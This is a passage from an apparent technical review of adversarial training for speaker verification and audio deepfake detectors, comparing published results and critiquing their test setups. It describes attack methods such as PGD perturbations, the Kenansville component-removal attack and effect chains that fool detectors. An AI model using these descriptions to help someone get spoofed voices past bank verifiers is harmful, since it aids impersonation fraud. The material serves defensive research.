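Training against PGD-10, a ten-step attack, raised accuracy under the 100-step PGD-100 from 0% to 43% and lowered accuracy on clean speech by two points. The trained model's accuracy fell from about 48% under PGD-10 to 45% under PGD-20 and barely changed with more steps. Jati and colleagues suspect that 20 to 30 steps are enough to push the samples to the edge of the perturbation budget. The training gave much weaker protection against the ℓ2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

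Training on random noise did not protect the model against attacks as training on PGD perturbations did. When Jati and colleagues added white noise of a similar size to the training data of an undefended model, clean accuracy rose by one percentage point, but accuracy under FGSM fell from 25% to 17% and accuracy under PGD-100 stayed at zero.

Adversarial Lipschitz regularisation, the third method in the table, tries to make the network's output change slowly everywhere. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

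max(0, ‖f(x) − f(x + δ)‖₁ / ‖δ‖₂ − K)

Here f gives the logarithm of each speaker's probability, and K is the steepest slope that carries no penalty. Changing each of 32,000 samples by 0.002 gives δ a length of about 0.36. If that moves the log-probabilities by 9 in total, the slope is 25, and with K = 10 the penalty is 15. The method finds the direction of δ by starting from random noise and taking one gradient step towards a larger change in the output. It doesn't use the speaker label.

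This produced the best clean accuracy, 96%, but no protection against PGD-100. It also needed 2,500 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 30 for the other methods. It probably failed because a single step finds only a moderately steep direction, and PGD goes on to find steeper ones.

### Why training on one-step attacks fails

FGSM training needs far less computation than PGD-10 training because it adds one attack step per batch instead of ten. But in the LibriSpeech test, it gave no protection against PGD-100 and lowered clean accuracy by 12 points.

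A known problem with training on FGSM examples is label leaking, in which the network learns to recognise the correct label from the alteration instead of the voice. This can happen because FGSM computes the alteration from the correct label, so the pattern of positive and negative changes contains information about it. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reported label leaking in image classifiers. After training on FGSM images, the classifiers were more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. The effect disappeared with many-step attacks, presumably because their patterns are more varied and harder to predict.

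Joshi and colleagues saw the same thing in speech. They trained a speaker classifier on FGSM examples with ε = 0.1, a budget large enough to be clearly audible. The classifier identified the correct speaker in 46.4% of clean recordings, 96.1% of recordings altered by FGSM with the same budget, and 37.5% of recordings altered by a many-step attack with that budget. Testing only with FGSM would have made the defence look nearly perfect.

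Hiding the true labels from the attack does not fully solve the problem. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) found the effect even without them, and instead attributes it to the fact that, after one-step training, moving an image in the FGSM direction can lower the loss.

This can happen because FGSM tests only one point. Suppose the loss rises as an audio sample moves from 0 to +0.001, then returns to its original level at +0.002. FGSM follows the initial slope in a single step to +0.002, where the altered recording is harmless. PGD takes steps of 0.0004 and recomputes the slope after each one, so it stays near the peak. A network trained with FGSM can therefore reduce its training loss by bending the loss curve in this way, without becoming any safer.

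*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) tracks an image classifier during FGSM training. Around the 13th epoch, its accuracy under FGSM attacks suddenly jumped and its accuracy under PGD-10 attacks collapsed.

Wong and colleagues remedied this for images by starting each alteration at a random point within the budget before taking the FGSM step. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, FGSM training without the random start gave 0% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack. The random start raised this to 44%, and a step 1.25 times the budget raised it to 46%, compared with 51% for seven-step PGD training on a similarly fast schedule. With a step of twice the budget, which always ends at the edge of the permitted range, accuracy fell back to 0%.

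Jati and colleagues started their FGSM training from the unaltered recording, a version of the method that also failed on images. Their result therefore does not rule out low-compute, one-step training for speech. Label leaking doesn't seem to explain the failure, because it would have made the model good at resisting FGSM, and theirs was slightly worse at that than the undefended model.

### Hybrid adversarial training

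Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Defense for Deep Speaker Recognition Using Hybrid Adversarial Training*, kept ten-step training but changed the attack to maximise an equally weighted sum of three losses.

The usual loss for the attack is cross-entropy, which pushes a recording away from its true speaker. The margin loss comes from the Carlini-Wagner attack. It compares the output for the true speaker with the highest output for any other speaker, and rewards the attack until the wrong speaker's output is higher by 50.

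Feature scattering does not use labels and works on a whole batch. It measures the cosine distance between the network's outputs for every clean recording and every altered one, then matches the two groups so that the average distance between matched recordings is as small as possible. That average is the loss, which the attack is designed to increase. Suppose a batch has two recordings, whose altered versions lie at distances of 0.1 and 0.2 from their own originals, and at 0.8 and 0.7 from each other's. Matching each with its own original gives an average of 0.15, and swapping them gives 0.75, so the loss is 0.15. Moving one altered recording onto another's original does not increase the loss if a matching with a small average distance remains.

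The attack uses all three losses, but the network then trains on the clean and altered recordings with ordinary cross-entropy. Pal and colleagues tested it on the same 251 speakers with the same budget.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-40 | Carlini-Wagner, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.55% | 6.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM | 97.64% | 57.04% | 9.59% | 12.37% |
| Feature scattering only | 96.12% | 82.85% | 53.19% | 32.54% |
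| PGD-10 | 97.30% | 88.78% | 75.55% | 75.34% |
| Hybrid | 97.68% | 90.06% | 78.84% | 78.52% |

The hybrid method beat PGD-10 training by 3.29 points under PGD-40. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022), which uses the same speakers and a similar split, has 2,887 test recordings. On a test of that size, the gain would be about 95 recordings, which is more than the choice of test recordings would explain. Pal and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between training runs.

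They present label leaking as a reason to use feature scattering, but their results don't support that argument very well. Feature scattering alone did much worse than PGD-10, which uses labels throughout, and label leaking is mainly a problem with one-step attacks. Their other argument, that a mixture of losses exposes the network to more varied alterations, fits the results better.

### The same defence scores 43% and 76%

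In the two LibriSpeech papers, both written by the same six people, nominally the same PGD-10 defence gave 43% accuracy under PGD-100 and 75.55% under PGD-40. Both papers used the same speakers, type of network, budget and step size.

The longer attack in the earlier paper explains little of the gap. Going from 10 to 100 steps lowered the earlier model's accuracy by only about five points, and the later model's accuracy was also fairly stable over that range.

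The loss weights do not explain it either. Both papers weight clean and altered recordings equally, at 0.5 each in the earlier paper and 1 each in the later one. Doubling both weights only doubles the slopes. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the optimiser in the later paper, this has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Adam, the optimiser in the earlier paper, divides each slope by its recent typical size, so the scale of the loss hardly matters.

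The two studies also differed in optimiser and length of training. Jati and colleagues ran Adam for 30 epochs with a learning rate of 0.001. Pal and colleagues ran SGD with momentum for 200 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and cutting it to 0.01 after 60 epochs and 0.001 after 90. Even without a defence, the later recipe gave a lower error rate on clean speech, 0.45% instead of 6%, but PGD still reduced the accuracy of both undefended models to zero.

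Longer training seems the most likely cause. Jati and colleagues chose 30 epochs because training accuracy had levelled off near 100%, but a network may need much longer to learn altered recordings that change on every pass. Neither paper varies the optimiser and the number of epochs separately, so this remains a guess.

The gap of more than 32 points is about ten times the gain from the hybrid losses, so comparing defences across papers is nearly worthless unless the training recipes match. Pal and colleagues retrained the PGD-10 baseline with their own recipe, which makes their 3.29-point gain more credible than a comparison with the earlier 43% would have been.

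### Larger networks and larger budgets

Joshi and colleagues started from a stronger model, a slimmed-down ResNet they pre-trained on 6,114 speakers from VoxCeleb2. They fine-tuned it to identify 40 LibriSpeech speakers and then trained it on adversarial examples. The attacks in the table are many-step attacks, equivalent to PGD, on the defended model.

| Training | Clean | Attack with ε = 0.001 | Attack with ε = 0.01 |
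|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| PGD, ε = 0.001 | 97.2% | 90.3% | 19.8% |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 70.9% | 66.9% | 39.2% |
| PGD, random ε up to 0.01 | 75.5% | 72.7% | 39.4% |
| FGSM, random ε up to 0.01 | 89.1% | 77.0% | 24.5% |

With a budget of 0.001, the defence worked well and lowered accuracy on clean speech by less than three points. With 0.01, it lowered that accuracy by 29 points and still failed on most of the altered recordings. PGD training with budgets above 0.01 did not converge. Drawing a new budget at random for each update recovered some of the lost accuracy, most of all for FGSM training, which had reached only 71.9% on clean speech with a fixed budget of 0.01.

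The larger budget matters because Wang and colleagues used ε = 0.01 in their loudspeaker attacks on verifiers. But Joshi and colleagues had only about four minutes of enrolment speech per person, and a network with more data might lose less.

### Few results for current speaker embeddings

Almost no research from 2025 and 2026 appears to adversarially train the networks that verifiers now use, such as ECAPA-TDNN, full-size ResNets and embeddings built on WavLM, a large pre-trained speech model. Recent work mostly leaves the verifier unchanged. *MDD* (2025) and the loudspeaker study by Wang and colleagues try to detect altered recordings, and *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* tries to clean them before the verifier processes them.

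Lan and colleagues noticed this preference in 2022 and attributed it to convenience, because a detector or filter can go in front of any verifier, while adversarial training has to be repeated for each model. The amount of computation required is probably another reason. The ECAPA-TDNN in the 2022 SASV challenge was trained on over 2,000 hours of speech, about twenty times as much as the LibriSpeech experiments used, and using PGD-10 would multiply the computation needed for that training by about eleven.

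The closest recent example comes from speech synthesis. In *Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defenses in Speaker Embedding based Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech System*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a ResNet34 speaker encoder, which represents the voice a synthesiser should copy. They altered each training recording to resemble another, randomly chosen speaker, then trained the encoder for three epochs on the clean and altered recordings with the true labels. These targeted attacks are closer to what an impostor does than the untargeted attacks on LibriSpeech. The success rate of PGD fell from 100% to 4%, but the encoder made more errors on ordinary verification trials. The test attacks and the encoder's training data both used recordings from VoxCeleb2, so the 4% may not hold for customers whose voices were not in the training data.

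## Adversarial training of the spoofing detector and the combined system

The training loop for a spoofing detector is the same as for a verifier, but adversarial training suits detectors better in two ways. A detector separates genuine speech from spoofs both in training and in use, whereas a verifier is trained to classify speakers who will not be among the system's users. A detector also has only two classes, so any attack that makes it misclassify a spoof leads it to accept the spoof as genuine, which is the error the attacker wants.

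### Labels, faint traces and new synthesisers

Engineers also have to decide whether to alter spoofed recordings, genuine ones, or both. Attackers alter spoofs, but if the training data contains altered spoofs and no altered genuine speech, the network can learn to treat the alteration itself as a sign of a spoof. This shortcut fails when an attack leaves different marks. Altering genuine speech too, while keeping its label, removes the shortcut, but it also trains the detector to accept altered human speech, including recordings that impostors make of their own voices and alter to fool the verifier.

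A second difficulty is that the traces of synthesis can be as faint as the attacker's changes. Suppose a synthesiser's only trace is a quiet tone with an amplitude of 0.001, and the attacker may change each sample by up to 0.002. The attacker can then remove the tone from a spoof or add it to a genuine recording, and no amount of training would let a detector reliably tell the two apart. Real detectors have more than one cue, but an attacker allowed larger changes can erase more of them.

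Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Hear You*, removed the lower frequencies from recordings to find which cues were used by the detector RawNet3, originally a speaker verification model. Its accuracy on genuine speech began to fall markedly only when they removed the sound below about 4 kHz, and its accuracy on fakes only when the cutoff reached about 6 kHz. So it relied heavily on high frequencies that listeners barely notice.

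A detector also has to handle synthesisers that did not exist when it was trained. In the ASVspoof 2019 logical access data, the same six systems made the spoofs in the training and development sets, but other systems made most of the spoofs in the test set. Robustness measured on familiar synthesisers may not extend to new ones.

### The first result, from 2020

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of ASV*, were among the first to defend detectors against adversarial examples. They used a SENet, which Liu and colleagues had already attacked successfully, and a convolutional network modelled on VGG, an image classifier. They trained both on unaltered recordings from the 2019 logical access data, then on PGD examples recomputed for every batch. PGD took ten steps of size 0.5 on the log power spectrogram, within a budget of 5, the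 largest in Liu and colleagues' attacks. The table gives accuracy before and after adversarial training.

| Test recordings | SENet, before | SENet, after | VGG, before | VGG, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.97% | 99.75% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| PGD | 48.32% | 92.40% | 37.06% | 98.60% |
| PGD, then median filter | 82.00% | 93.74% | 92.72% | 98.96% |
| PGD, then mean filter | 82.39% | 93.76% | 93.95% | 99.24% |
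| PGD, then Gaussian filter | 78.93% | 83.72% | 84.39% | 87.22% |

Adversarial training restored most of the lost accuracy and barely reduced accuracy on unaltered recordings. The filters, which replace each cell of the spectrogram with the median or an average of the cells around it, also helped a lot without retraining. Wu and colleagues explain this by assuming that the attacker does not know about the filter. After adversarial training, the median and mean filters raised accuracy by at most 1.4 points, while the Gaussian filter lowered SENet's accuracy by nearly 9 points and VGG's by more than 11. The Gaussian filter probably blurred traces that the retrained networks needed.

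These figures are accuracies rather than equal error rates, so they depend on the mix of spoofed and genuine recordings. Zhang and colleagues count about 109,000 spoofs and 12,000 genuine recordings in the 2019 data, so a detector that called everything a spoof would be about 90% accurate. If the recordings in this test had a similar mix, SENet's 7.6% error rate under attack could mean that it rejected three quarters of the altered genuine speech. VGG's error rate was 1.4%, so it could have rejected only a much smaller share.

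The test was also easy in other ways. Wu and colleagues deliberately used the development set, whose spoofs come from the same synthesisers as the training data, and left differently distributed data for future work. They altered spectrograms rather than audio, and tested with the same attack and settings as in training. Their version of PGD may also be weaker than the usual one. It keeps a step only if that makes the wrong label more likely. After a rejected step, the next one starts from the same point with the same gradient, so it fails too, and the attack makes no further progress.

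### Training on several attacks

Kawa, Plata and Syga (2022), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection*, attacked the waveform and trained on adversarial examples from three methods, each at three strengths: FGSM, a ten-step PGD with an ℓ2 budget, and FAB, which searches for a small alteration that just crosses the decision boundary. Ten volunteers judged the distortion imperceptible at the lowest strength, while the higher strengths could add slight background noise.

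Some attacks are easier to learn than others, so Kawa and colleagues adjust how often each appears in training. The method keeps a probability w for every attack, and one for leaving the recordings unaltered. After a batch with attack i, it updates

wᵢ ← 0.2 · min(lossᵢ, 1) + 0.8 · wᵢ

It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 and averages them with fixed targets, which are one third for unaltered recordings and an equal share of the remaining two thirds for each attack. If the method begins from these targets and uses three attacks, each attack starts at 22.2%. A loss of 2 on a PGD batch raises the probability of PGD to 27.5%, and a loss of 0.1 lowers it to 21.2%. The cap on the loss and the averaging prevent one difficult attack from crowding out the others.

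They applied this to an LCNN they had already trained, because adversarial training from scratch did not converge. SpecRNet, one of the substitutes in the table, is another small detector with the same input features as the LCNN. RawNet3 is about 33 times the LCNN's size and works on the waveform.

| Attack on the LCNN | EER before | EER after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 8.8% |
| FGSM, white-box | 71–81% | 10–11% |
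| PGD, white-box | 95–98% | 12–19% |
| FAB, white-box | 63% | 10–12% |
| Crafted against SpecRNet, average | 20.0% | 13.1% |
| Crafted against RawNet3, average | 5.7% | 9.6% |

Adversarial training cut the average EER under white-box attacks, where the attacker has the model, from 78.7% to 12.5%. Kawa and colleagues call the new EER on unaltered recordings satisfactory, but it is almost four times the old one. Because of this increase, the defence made the detector worse against audio crafted against RawNet3, which had done the undefended LCNN little harm. The average EER under transfer attacks from both substitute models fell only from 12.8% to 11.3%.

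The benefit of choosing attacks adaptively is also less clear than the overall result. A simplified version, without the averaging or the gradual update, did worse than choosing attacks at random. Adding the gradual update made it slightly better than random, but it improved clearly only with the fixed targets. Keeping a steady share of unaltered recordings may therefore have mattered more than finding the hardest attack. The data covers more than 100 ways of making fakes, but the same ones appear in training and testing.

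The 2025 benchmark by Uddin and colleagues includes unfamiliar data. They trained four of their better detectors on eight kinds of alteration with randomly chosen settings. Four use the model's gradients: FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the decision boundary as flat and steps across it. The other four are pitch shifting, filtering, added noise and coarser quantisation. Before this training, the two detectors that take waveforms had an EER of about 38%, averaged over the eight alterations, and the two that take spectrograms had about 58%. After it, their average EERs were 28% and 18%.

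Uddin and colleagues conclude that the defended detectors are still worse than undefended ones on unaltered audio. This holds for the four detectors they chose for adversarial training, though only just for the spectrogram detectors. Before that training, the EERs were about 24% for the waveform detectors and 17% for the spectrogram detectors. Their higher undefended averages, 30% and 19% respectively, seem to contradict the conclusion because they cover all twelve detectors in the benchmark.

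The gap for spectrograms is small overall but differs greatly between datasets. This table compares the two spectrogram detectors on the three datasets that supplied training data and on the two that did not, ASVspoof 5 and WaveFake.

| Average EER of the spectrogram detectors | Familiar datasets | Unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, unaltered recordings | 13% | 23% |
| Adversarial training, altered recordings | 6% | 36% |

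On familiar datasets, the defended detectors did better on altered recordings than the originals did on unaltered ones, but on WaveFake the EERs rose from 4% and 8% to 25% and 30%. The defence therefore seems to have worked mainly on familiar kinds of speech. The benchmark combines all the alterations into one figure per dataset, so it does not show how these detectors perform under PGD alone.

### Restricting the alteration to high frequencies

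Zhang and colleagues first tried adversarial training on RawNet3 with ordinary waveform perturbations, and it failed. They then developed frequency-selective adversarial training, or F-SAT, which alters only the high frequencies that the detector relies on most. F-SAT computes the strength and phase of each frequency in short stretches of sound and changes the strengths within a chosen band:

X′ = (|X| + Dδ) · e^(jφ)

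|X| holds the magnitudes and φ the phases. The mask D is 1 inside the band and 0 outside it. With audio at 16,000 samples per second and a 512-point transform, the band from 4 to 8 kHz covers frequency bins 128 to 256. F-SAT converts the result back into a waveform before the detector processes it, computes gradients through the whole chain, and repeats these steps. The training loss adds the loss on the altered recording to the loss on the original. Overall accuracy was best when the loss on the altered recording had a weight of only 0.1.

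The table gives RawNet3's accuracy with each kind of training. Every version except the first also used random augmentation, which distorts training recordings with noise, filters and similar effects.

| Training | Genuine, unaltered | Fakes, unaltered | Fakes, waveform attack | Fakes, frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% | 75.9% | 3.5% | 8.3% |
| Augmentation only | 97.6% | 94.7% | 66.1% | 57.3% |
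| Waveform perturbations | 94.7% | 82.5% | 12.4% | 15.2% |
| F-SAT, 0–8 kHz | 97.7% | 81.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| F-SAT, 4–8 kHz | 97.5% | 96.4% | 88.0% | 91.5% |

Training on waveform perturbations worked much worse against the waveform attack than augmentation alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such perturbations disturb too many useful features at once. But Kawa and colleagues trained an LCNN on waveform attacks with good results, so the poor result may be due to the training recipe or the network. The choice of band explains only part of F-SAT's success. Altering frequency strengths over the whole range raised accuracy on fakes under the waveform attack from 12.4% to 79.5%, and restricting the changes to 4–8 kHz added 8.5 points. The restriction helped more under the frequency attack, where it raised accuracy on fakes from 75.1% to 91.5%, and on unaltered fakes, where it raised accuracy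 from 81.8% to 96.4%.

The attacks in these tests were weak. The waveform attack took two steps of 0.00004 within a budget of 0.0001, so starting from the original recording, it could not reach the limit. The speech was 58 dB louder than the alteration, compared with about 30 dB in the LibriSpeech experiments on speaker classifiers. The success of random augmentation also suggests that the attacks were weak, since random noise had given those classifiers no protection against PGD.

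The test set included fakes from seven sources absent from training. On some of these, the complete method beat other detectors by up to 50 percentage points. Much of that gain probably comes from the augmentation, because F-SAT added only 1.7 points on unaltered fakes overall. Banks face another problem because a conventional telephone line carries almost nothing above 3.4 kHz, so a caller's recording may not contain the band that F-SAT protects.

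Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, adapted the idea to a detector built on Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio. They ran five PGD steps on a chosen band of the mel spectrogram, without converting the result back into sound. They kept Whisper's encoder fixed and trained only the layers after it on the altered spectrograms. The detector's average EER was 1.51% on three deepfake datasets, and its EERs were 3.9% to 5.7% on languages absent from training. These results on ordinary fakes support using adversarial examples to improve general accuracy, but they do not measure resistance to an attacker.

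### Separate statistics for altered recordings

Wang and Hansen (2024) had the same aim two years earlier. In *Toward Improving Synthetic Audio Spoofing Detection Robustness via Meta-learning and Disentangled Training*, they use adversarial examples as extra training data for catching new kinds of spoof. They make these examples only from spoofs, and they change how the network processes them.

Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale internal values according to their average and spread in the current batch. Altered recordings can have different averages from unaltered ones. If a value averages 0 for unaltered recordings and 4 for an equal number of altered ones, the mixed batch has an average of 2, which is wrong for both. Wang and Hansen therefore add a second set of normalisation layers for the altered recordings only. Both kinds of recording share the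 rest of the network, so the detector can learn from the altered recordings without distorting the statistics for the unaltered ones.

The detector, a version of RawNet2, had an EER of 0.87% on the 2019 logical access test, which includes unfamiliar synthesisers. This result is for ordinary spoofs and for the whole system, which also has a new loss function, an attention module and a meta-learning training scheme meant to prepare it for unseen spoofs. The design has an obvious weakness against real attackers, because a bank does not know which recordings someone has altered and so cannot send them to the second set of layers.

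### Attacks from generators and automated searches

Other developers train detectors on attacks made without a gradient search on each recording. *SHIELD* (Uddin, Khan and colleagues, 2025) uses a generative network as the attacker, which learns to turn fakes into versions that several detectors accept. Its three generators reduced the average accuracy of seven detectors on ASVspoof 2019 from 95.5% to between 49% and 70%. RawNet3's accuracy was 0.3% against one generator and 99.2% against another.

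SHIELD passes every recording through its own generator and gives the detector both the original and the output. The idea is that genuine speech changes noticeably in this step, while a fake that has already been through a generator changes little. A network learns embeddings that place genuine pairs close together and far from attacked pairs, and a small classifier then makes the decision. The method is related to adversarial training, but the attack generators do not adapt to the new detector as it learns.

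| Setting | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild | HalfTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same generator for attack and defence | 98.1% | 98.6% | 99.6% |
| Different generators | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| SENet with the 2020 defence | 68.3% | 53.1% | 57.5% |
| LCNN with the adaptive defence | 85.1% | 60.4% | 60.2% |

Uddin and colleagues describe the second setting, in which the attacker's generator differs from SHIELD's own, as a test on unknown attacks. However, they do not say that they kept the attacker's generator out of the training data. The comparison with the two earlier defences may be unfair for the same reason, since those detectors were trained on gradient attacks. The comparison still suggests that robustness to PGD gives limited protection against a generator. The results cover only genuine speech and attacked fakes, so they do not show how well SHIELD recognises unaltered fakes.

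*Proteus* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed, 2026) describes a system from Resemble AI, a company that sells a deepfake detector. The system instead searches for chains of everyday effects, such as room echo, compression, background noise and music, and needs only the detector's scores. A chain counts only if a speech recogniser still transcribes the recording with a word error rate below 15% and the speaker embedding keeps a cosine similarity above 0.80 with the original.

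About 110 settings give more than a million possible chains of three effects, so Proteus extends only the most effective chains at each length. The search on four genuine and four fake recordings produced 17,405 candidates, of which 4,847 passed the quality checks. A chain's effectiveness depended on which effects it combined and in what order. In one chain, a simulated room raised the score for "fake" by 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, automatic volume control added 0.13, and MP3 compression then added 0.51.

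The 100 most effective chains all made genuine speech look fake. Artificial reverberation followed by the Opus codec moved one genuine recording's score by 0.99. Müller and colleagues mainly worry that someone could discredit authentic recordings this way. The same weakness would lead a bank to refuse a real customer who calls from an echoing room.

Resemble AI applies the most effective chains to both genuine and fake training recordings, retrains the detector and runs the search again. This is a slower form of adversarial training, with a new attack for each version of the model instead of each batch. Müller and colleagues give no error rates before and after retraining, so their account shows that a company can make this part of routine development, but not how much it helps. Eight recordings are also too few to estimate how often real calls would fail.

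### Training attacker and detector together

For combined systems, the most direct evidence comes from Gomez-Alanis, Gonzalez-Lopez and Peinado (2022), in *GANBA*. GANBA extends their transformation network, which learns to get spoofs past the detector without changing the voice. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Update the attack network, with the verifier and detector fixed.
2. Update the detector to separate genuine speech from spoofs, including the altered ones.

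Each side therefore learns against the latest version of the other. The attack network has no perturbation budget.

They tested the defence on the 2019 evaluation data, which includes unfamiliar synthesisers. The attacker used a SENet as a substitute for the LCNN detector under attack. The joint EER covers both models, as in their earlier study.

| Attack | Detector training | Joint EER, logical access | Joint EER, physical access |
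|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 19.9% | 13.1% |
| GANBA | Ordinary | 50.1% | 40.1% |
| GANBA | FGSM examples | 40.1% | 35.4% |
| GANBA | PGD examples | 38.4% | 34.3% |
| GANBA | GANBA examples | 19.7% | 12.5% |
| GANBA | Together with the attack network | 18.5% | 11.4% |

Training on GANBA examples almost completely removed the effect of the GANBA attack, while training on FGSM or PGD examples did little to reduce it. Training the two networks together, in alternation, lowered the joint EER by only another 1.1 points in each scenario, so most of the benefit came from training on the right kind of attack.

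Gomez-Alanis and colleagues also conclude that the retrained detector is better at catching ordinary spoofs, because its joint EERs of 17.7% and 11.2% are lower than the original system's 19.9% and 13.1%. But the lower figures are for spoofs altered with FGSM, and they published no results for the retrained detector on unaltered spoofs. A detector that had learned to recognise signs of alteration could produce the same figures.

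### The verifier never trains on the joint attack

GANBA uses both the verifier and the detector to craft its attacks, but trains only the detector on them. The verifier's embedding network is trained on genuine speech or kept fixed. With spoofs counted as false claims, the verifier's EER was 30.6% before the defence and between 29% and 31% in every defended logical access test. No published experiment appears to train a separate verifier and detector on attacks against both and then measure how often a new joint attack succeeds.

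One obstacle is that the verifier has no obvious label for an altered spoof. If the recording imitates Alice well, labelling it "Alice" trains the verifier to accept the fraud, while labelling it "not Alice" may train it to reject the real Alice too. An integrated model avoids this problem because its correct output is to reject the recording. Adversarial training would be easier to define for such a model, but the model's resistance to a joint attack is also untested.

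In a cascade, a robust detector could stop altered spoofs even if the verifier accepted all of them. It would not necessarily stop an impostor who alters their own live speech, and the studies disagree about how the detector should treat such speech. Wu and colleagues keep the label "genuine" on altered human speech, which trains the detector to pass it to the verifier. Gomez-Alanis and colleagues leave it out of their attacks because they consider it no longer genuine. Their detector is therefore trained on no examples of it under either label, and the verifier, which has had no adversarial training, may be the only model that can stop the impostor.

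## Unseen and adaptive attacks on adversarially trained models

PGD training prepares a network for the alterations that one attack can find within one budget. An attacker can instead use a larger budget, limit the alteration differently, take more or smaller steps, change the sound without using gradients, or adapt the attack to the defence. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, appears to be the fullest study of how these choices affect adversarially trained speaker models. The survey by Kamel and colleagues, which covers research up to March 2026, by design does not rerun attacks under common conditions.

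Chen and colleagues released their attacks and defences as a test platform called SpeakerGuard. They used the same 251 LibriSpeech speakers, type of network and budget (ε = 0.002) as Jati and colleagues, and trained against PGD-10 for 300 epochs. They saved every altered recording as ordinary 16-bit audio before testing it, because rounding to 16 bits can undo an alteration. The table gives the share of 2,887 test recordings that each model assigned to the right speaker.

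| Attack | Ordinary training | PGD-10 training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.06% | 95.67% |
| FGSM | 19.61% | 75.20% |
| PGD-10 | 0% | 58.19% |
| PGD-100 | 0% | 53.83% |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 | 0% | 0% |
| FakeBob (black-box) | 0.35% | 85.63% |
| SirenAttack (black-box) | 0.38% | 86.73% |
| Kenansville (black-box) | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The 53.83% under PGD-100 is about 11 points higher than Jati and colleagues' result. Chen and colleagues trained for ten times as many epochs, which fits the guess that the earlier model was trained too briefly. FakeBob and SirenAttack use only the model's outputs. SirenAttack moves a swarm of candidate alterations towards the most successful ones. Testing with only FakeBob and SirenAttack would have missed about two thirds of the errors that PGD-100 caused.

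### Larger budgets, other norms and smaller steps

Robustness can fall quickly when an attack exceeds the perturbation budget used in training. For example, the classifier that Joshi and colleagues trained with ε = 0.001 failed on most recordings when the attacker could use ε = 0.01.

The ℓ2 attack in the table reduces both models to 0%, which is even worse than the 9% that Jati and colleagues found. Because this attack has no fixed budget, the models should be compared by how much noise it needs. The speech was 55.9 dB louder than the noise for the ordinary model and 37.0 dB louder for the PGD-trained one, so adversarial training forced the attacker to use about 78 times as much noise power.

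That is a real gain, but an alteration 37 dB below the speech is still quiet. In the same study, PGD alterations with ε = 0.002 were about 31 dB below the speech, though on a different model. The ℓ2 attack can succeed with less power because it can distribute that power unevenly. Changing all 32,000 samples of a two-second recording by 0.002 takes the same total energy as changing 320 of them by 0.02. The second alteration is ten times the training limit at every sample it changes, so the network was not trained on anything like it.

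Even when an attack stays within the perturbation limit used in training, its success depends on the step size. Chen and colleagues later tuned PGD on a random 1,000 of the test recordings. With 100 steps, reducing the step size from 0.0004 to 0.00005 lowered the PGD-trained model's accuracy to 47.0%. This is nearly seven points below the figure for the full test set, a gap too large to be explained by the choice of recordings. They suspect that large steps make the attack jump back and forth between directions. Small steps avoid this, but the attack needs many of them, because ten steps of 0.00005 can move a sample by only 0.0005. A hundred can move it by 0.005, which is more than the full width of the permitted range. Steps smaller than 0.00005 made the attack weaker again.

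### Kenansville: removing sound instead of adding noise

Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, designed an attack for dissidents who want to evade automatic telephone surveillance. It rests on the idea that speech models rely on parts of the sound that people do not need. The attack works as follows:

1. Split the recording into components, such as its frequencies.
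2. Discard every component weaker than a threshold.
3. Rebuild the sound from the rest and submit it.
4. Lower the threshold if the model was fooled and raise it if not, then repeat.

If a short stretch of sound has four components with strengths of 10, 6, 1 and 0.5, discarding the two weakest removes only 0.9% of its energy. The search uses no gradients and fewer than 15 queries per recording. Abdullah and colleagues also report that the altered audio works on models the attacker has never queried and still works after being sent over a mobile phone network.

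PGD training gave no protection against Kenansville. Chen and colleagues' two models each identified the speaker in just one of the 2,887 recordings. They attribute this to the difference between signal processing and the optimised noise used in training. The size of the alteration probably matters as much. In their tests on another model, the speech was only 8.7 dB louder than the alteration. For speech with a root-mean-square level of 0.06, the alteration would be about 0.022, or eleven times the training budget. Abdullah and colleagues found no significant difference in how listeners perceived the original and altered audio, but in Chen and colleagues' tests, Kenansville's output scored well below PGD's on an automatic measure of speech quality.

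When Chen and colleagues trained a model on Kenansville examples, it became no more robust to the attack and much less accurate on ordinary speech. They suggest that the examples are too weak to represent the worst case, because the attack's search stops close to the point where the model changes its answer. Abdullah and colleagues had also found that adversarial training helped only slightly and greatly reduced accuracy.

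For a bank, the danger is limited because Kenansville is untargeted, so an impostor cannot use it to sound like a chosen customer.

### Two ways to attack through a defence

Many defences put a transformation g in front of the model, such as compression, smoothing or added noise. An attack computed on the model alone ignores g, which may then destroy the attacker's changes to the recording. An adaptive attack optimises the recording so that it still fools the model after the transformation. This is straightforward if g is a fixed, differentiable filter, because the attacker can compute gradients through it. Random transformations and those without useful gradients each require one more technique. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes both techniques as standard tools.

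Expectation over transformation, or EOT, deals with randomness. If the defence adds fresh noise to each recording, the gradient from one run reflects that particular noise. The attacker therefore runs the defence R times and averages:

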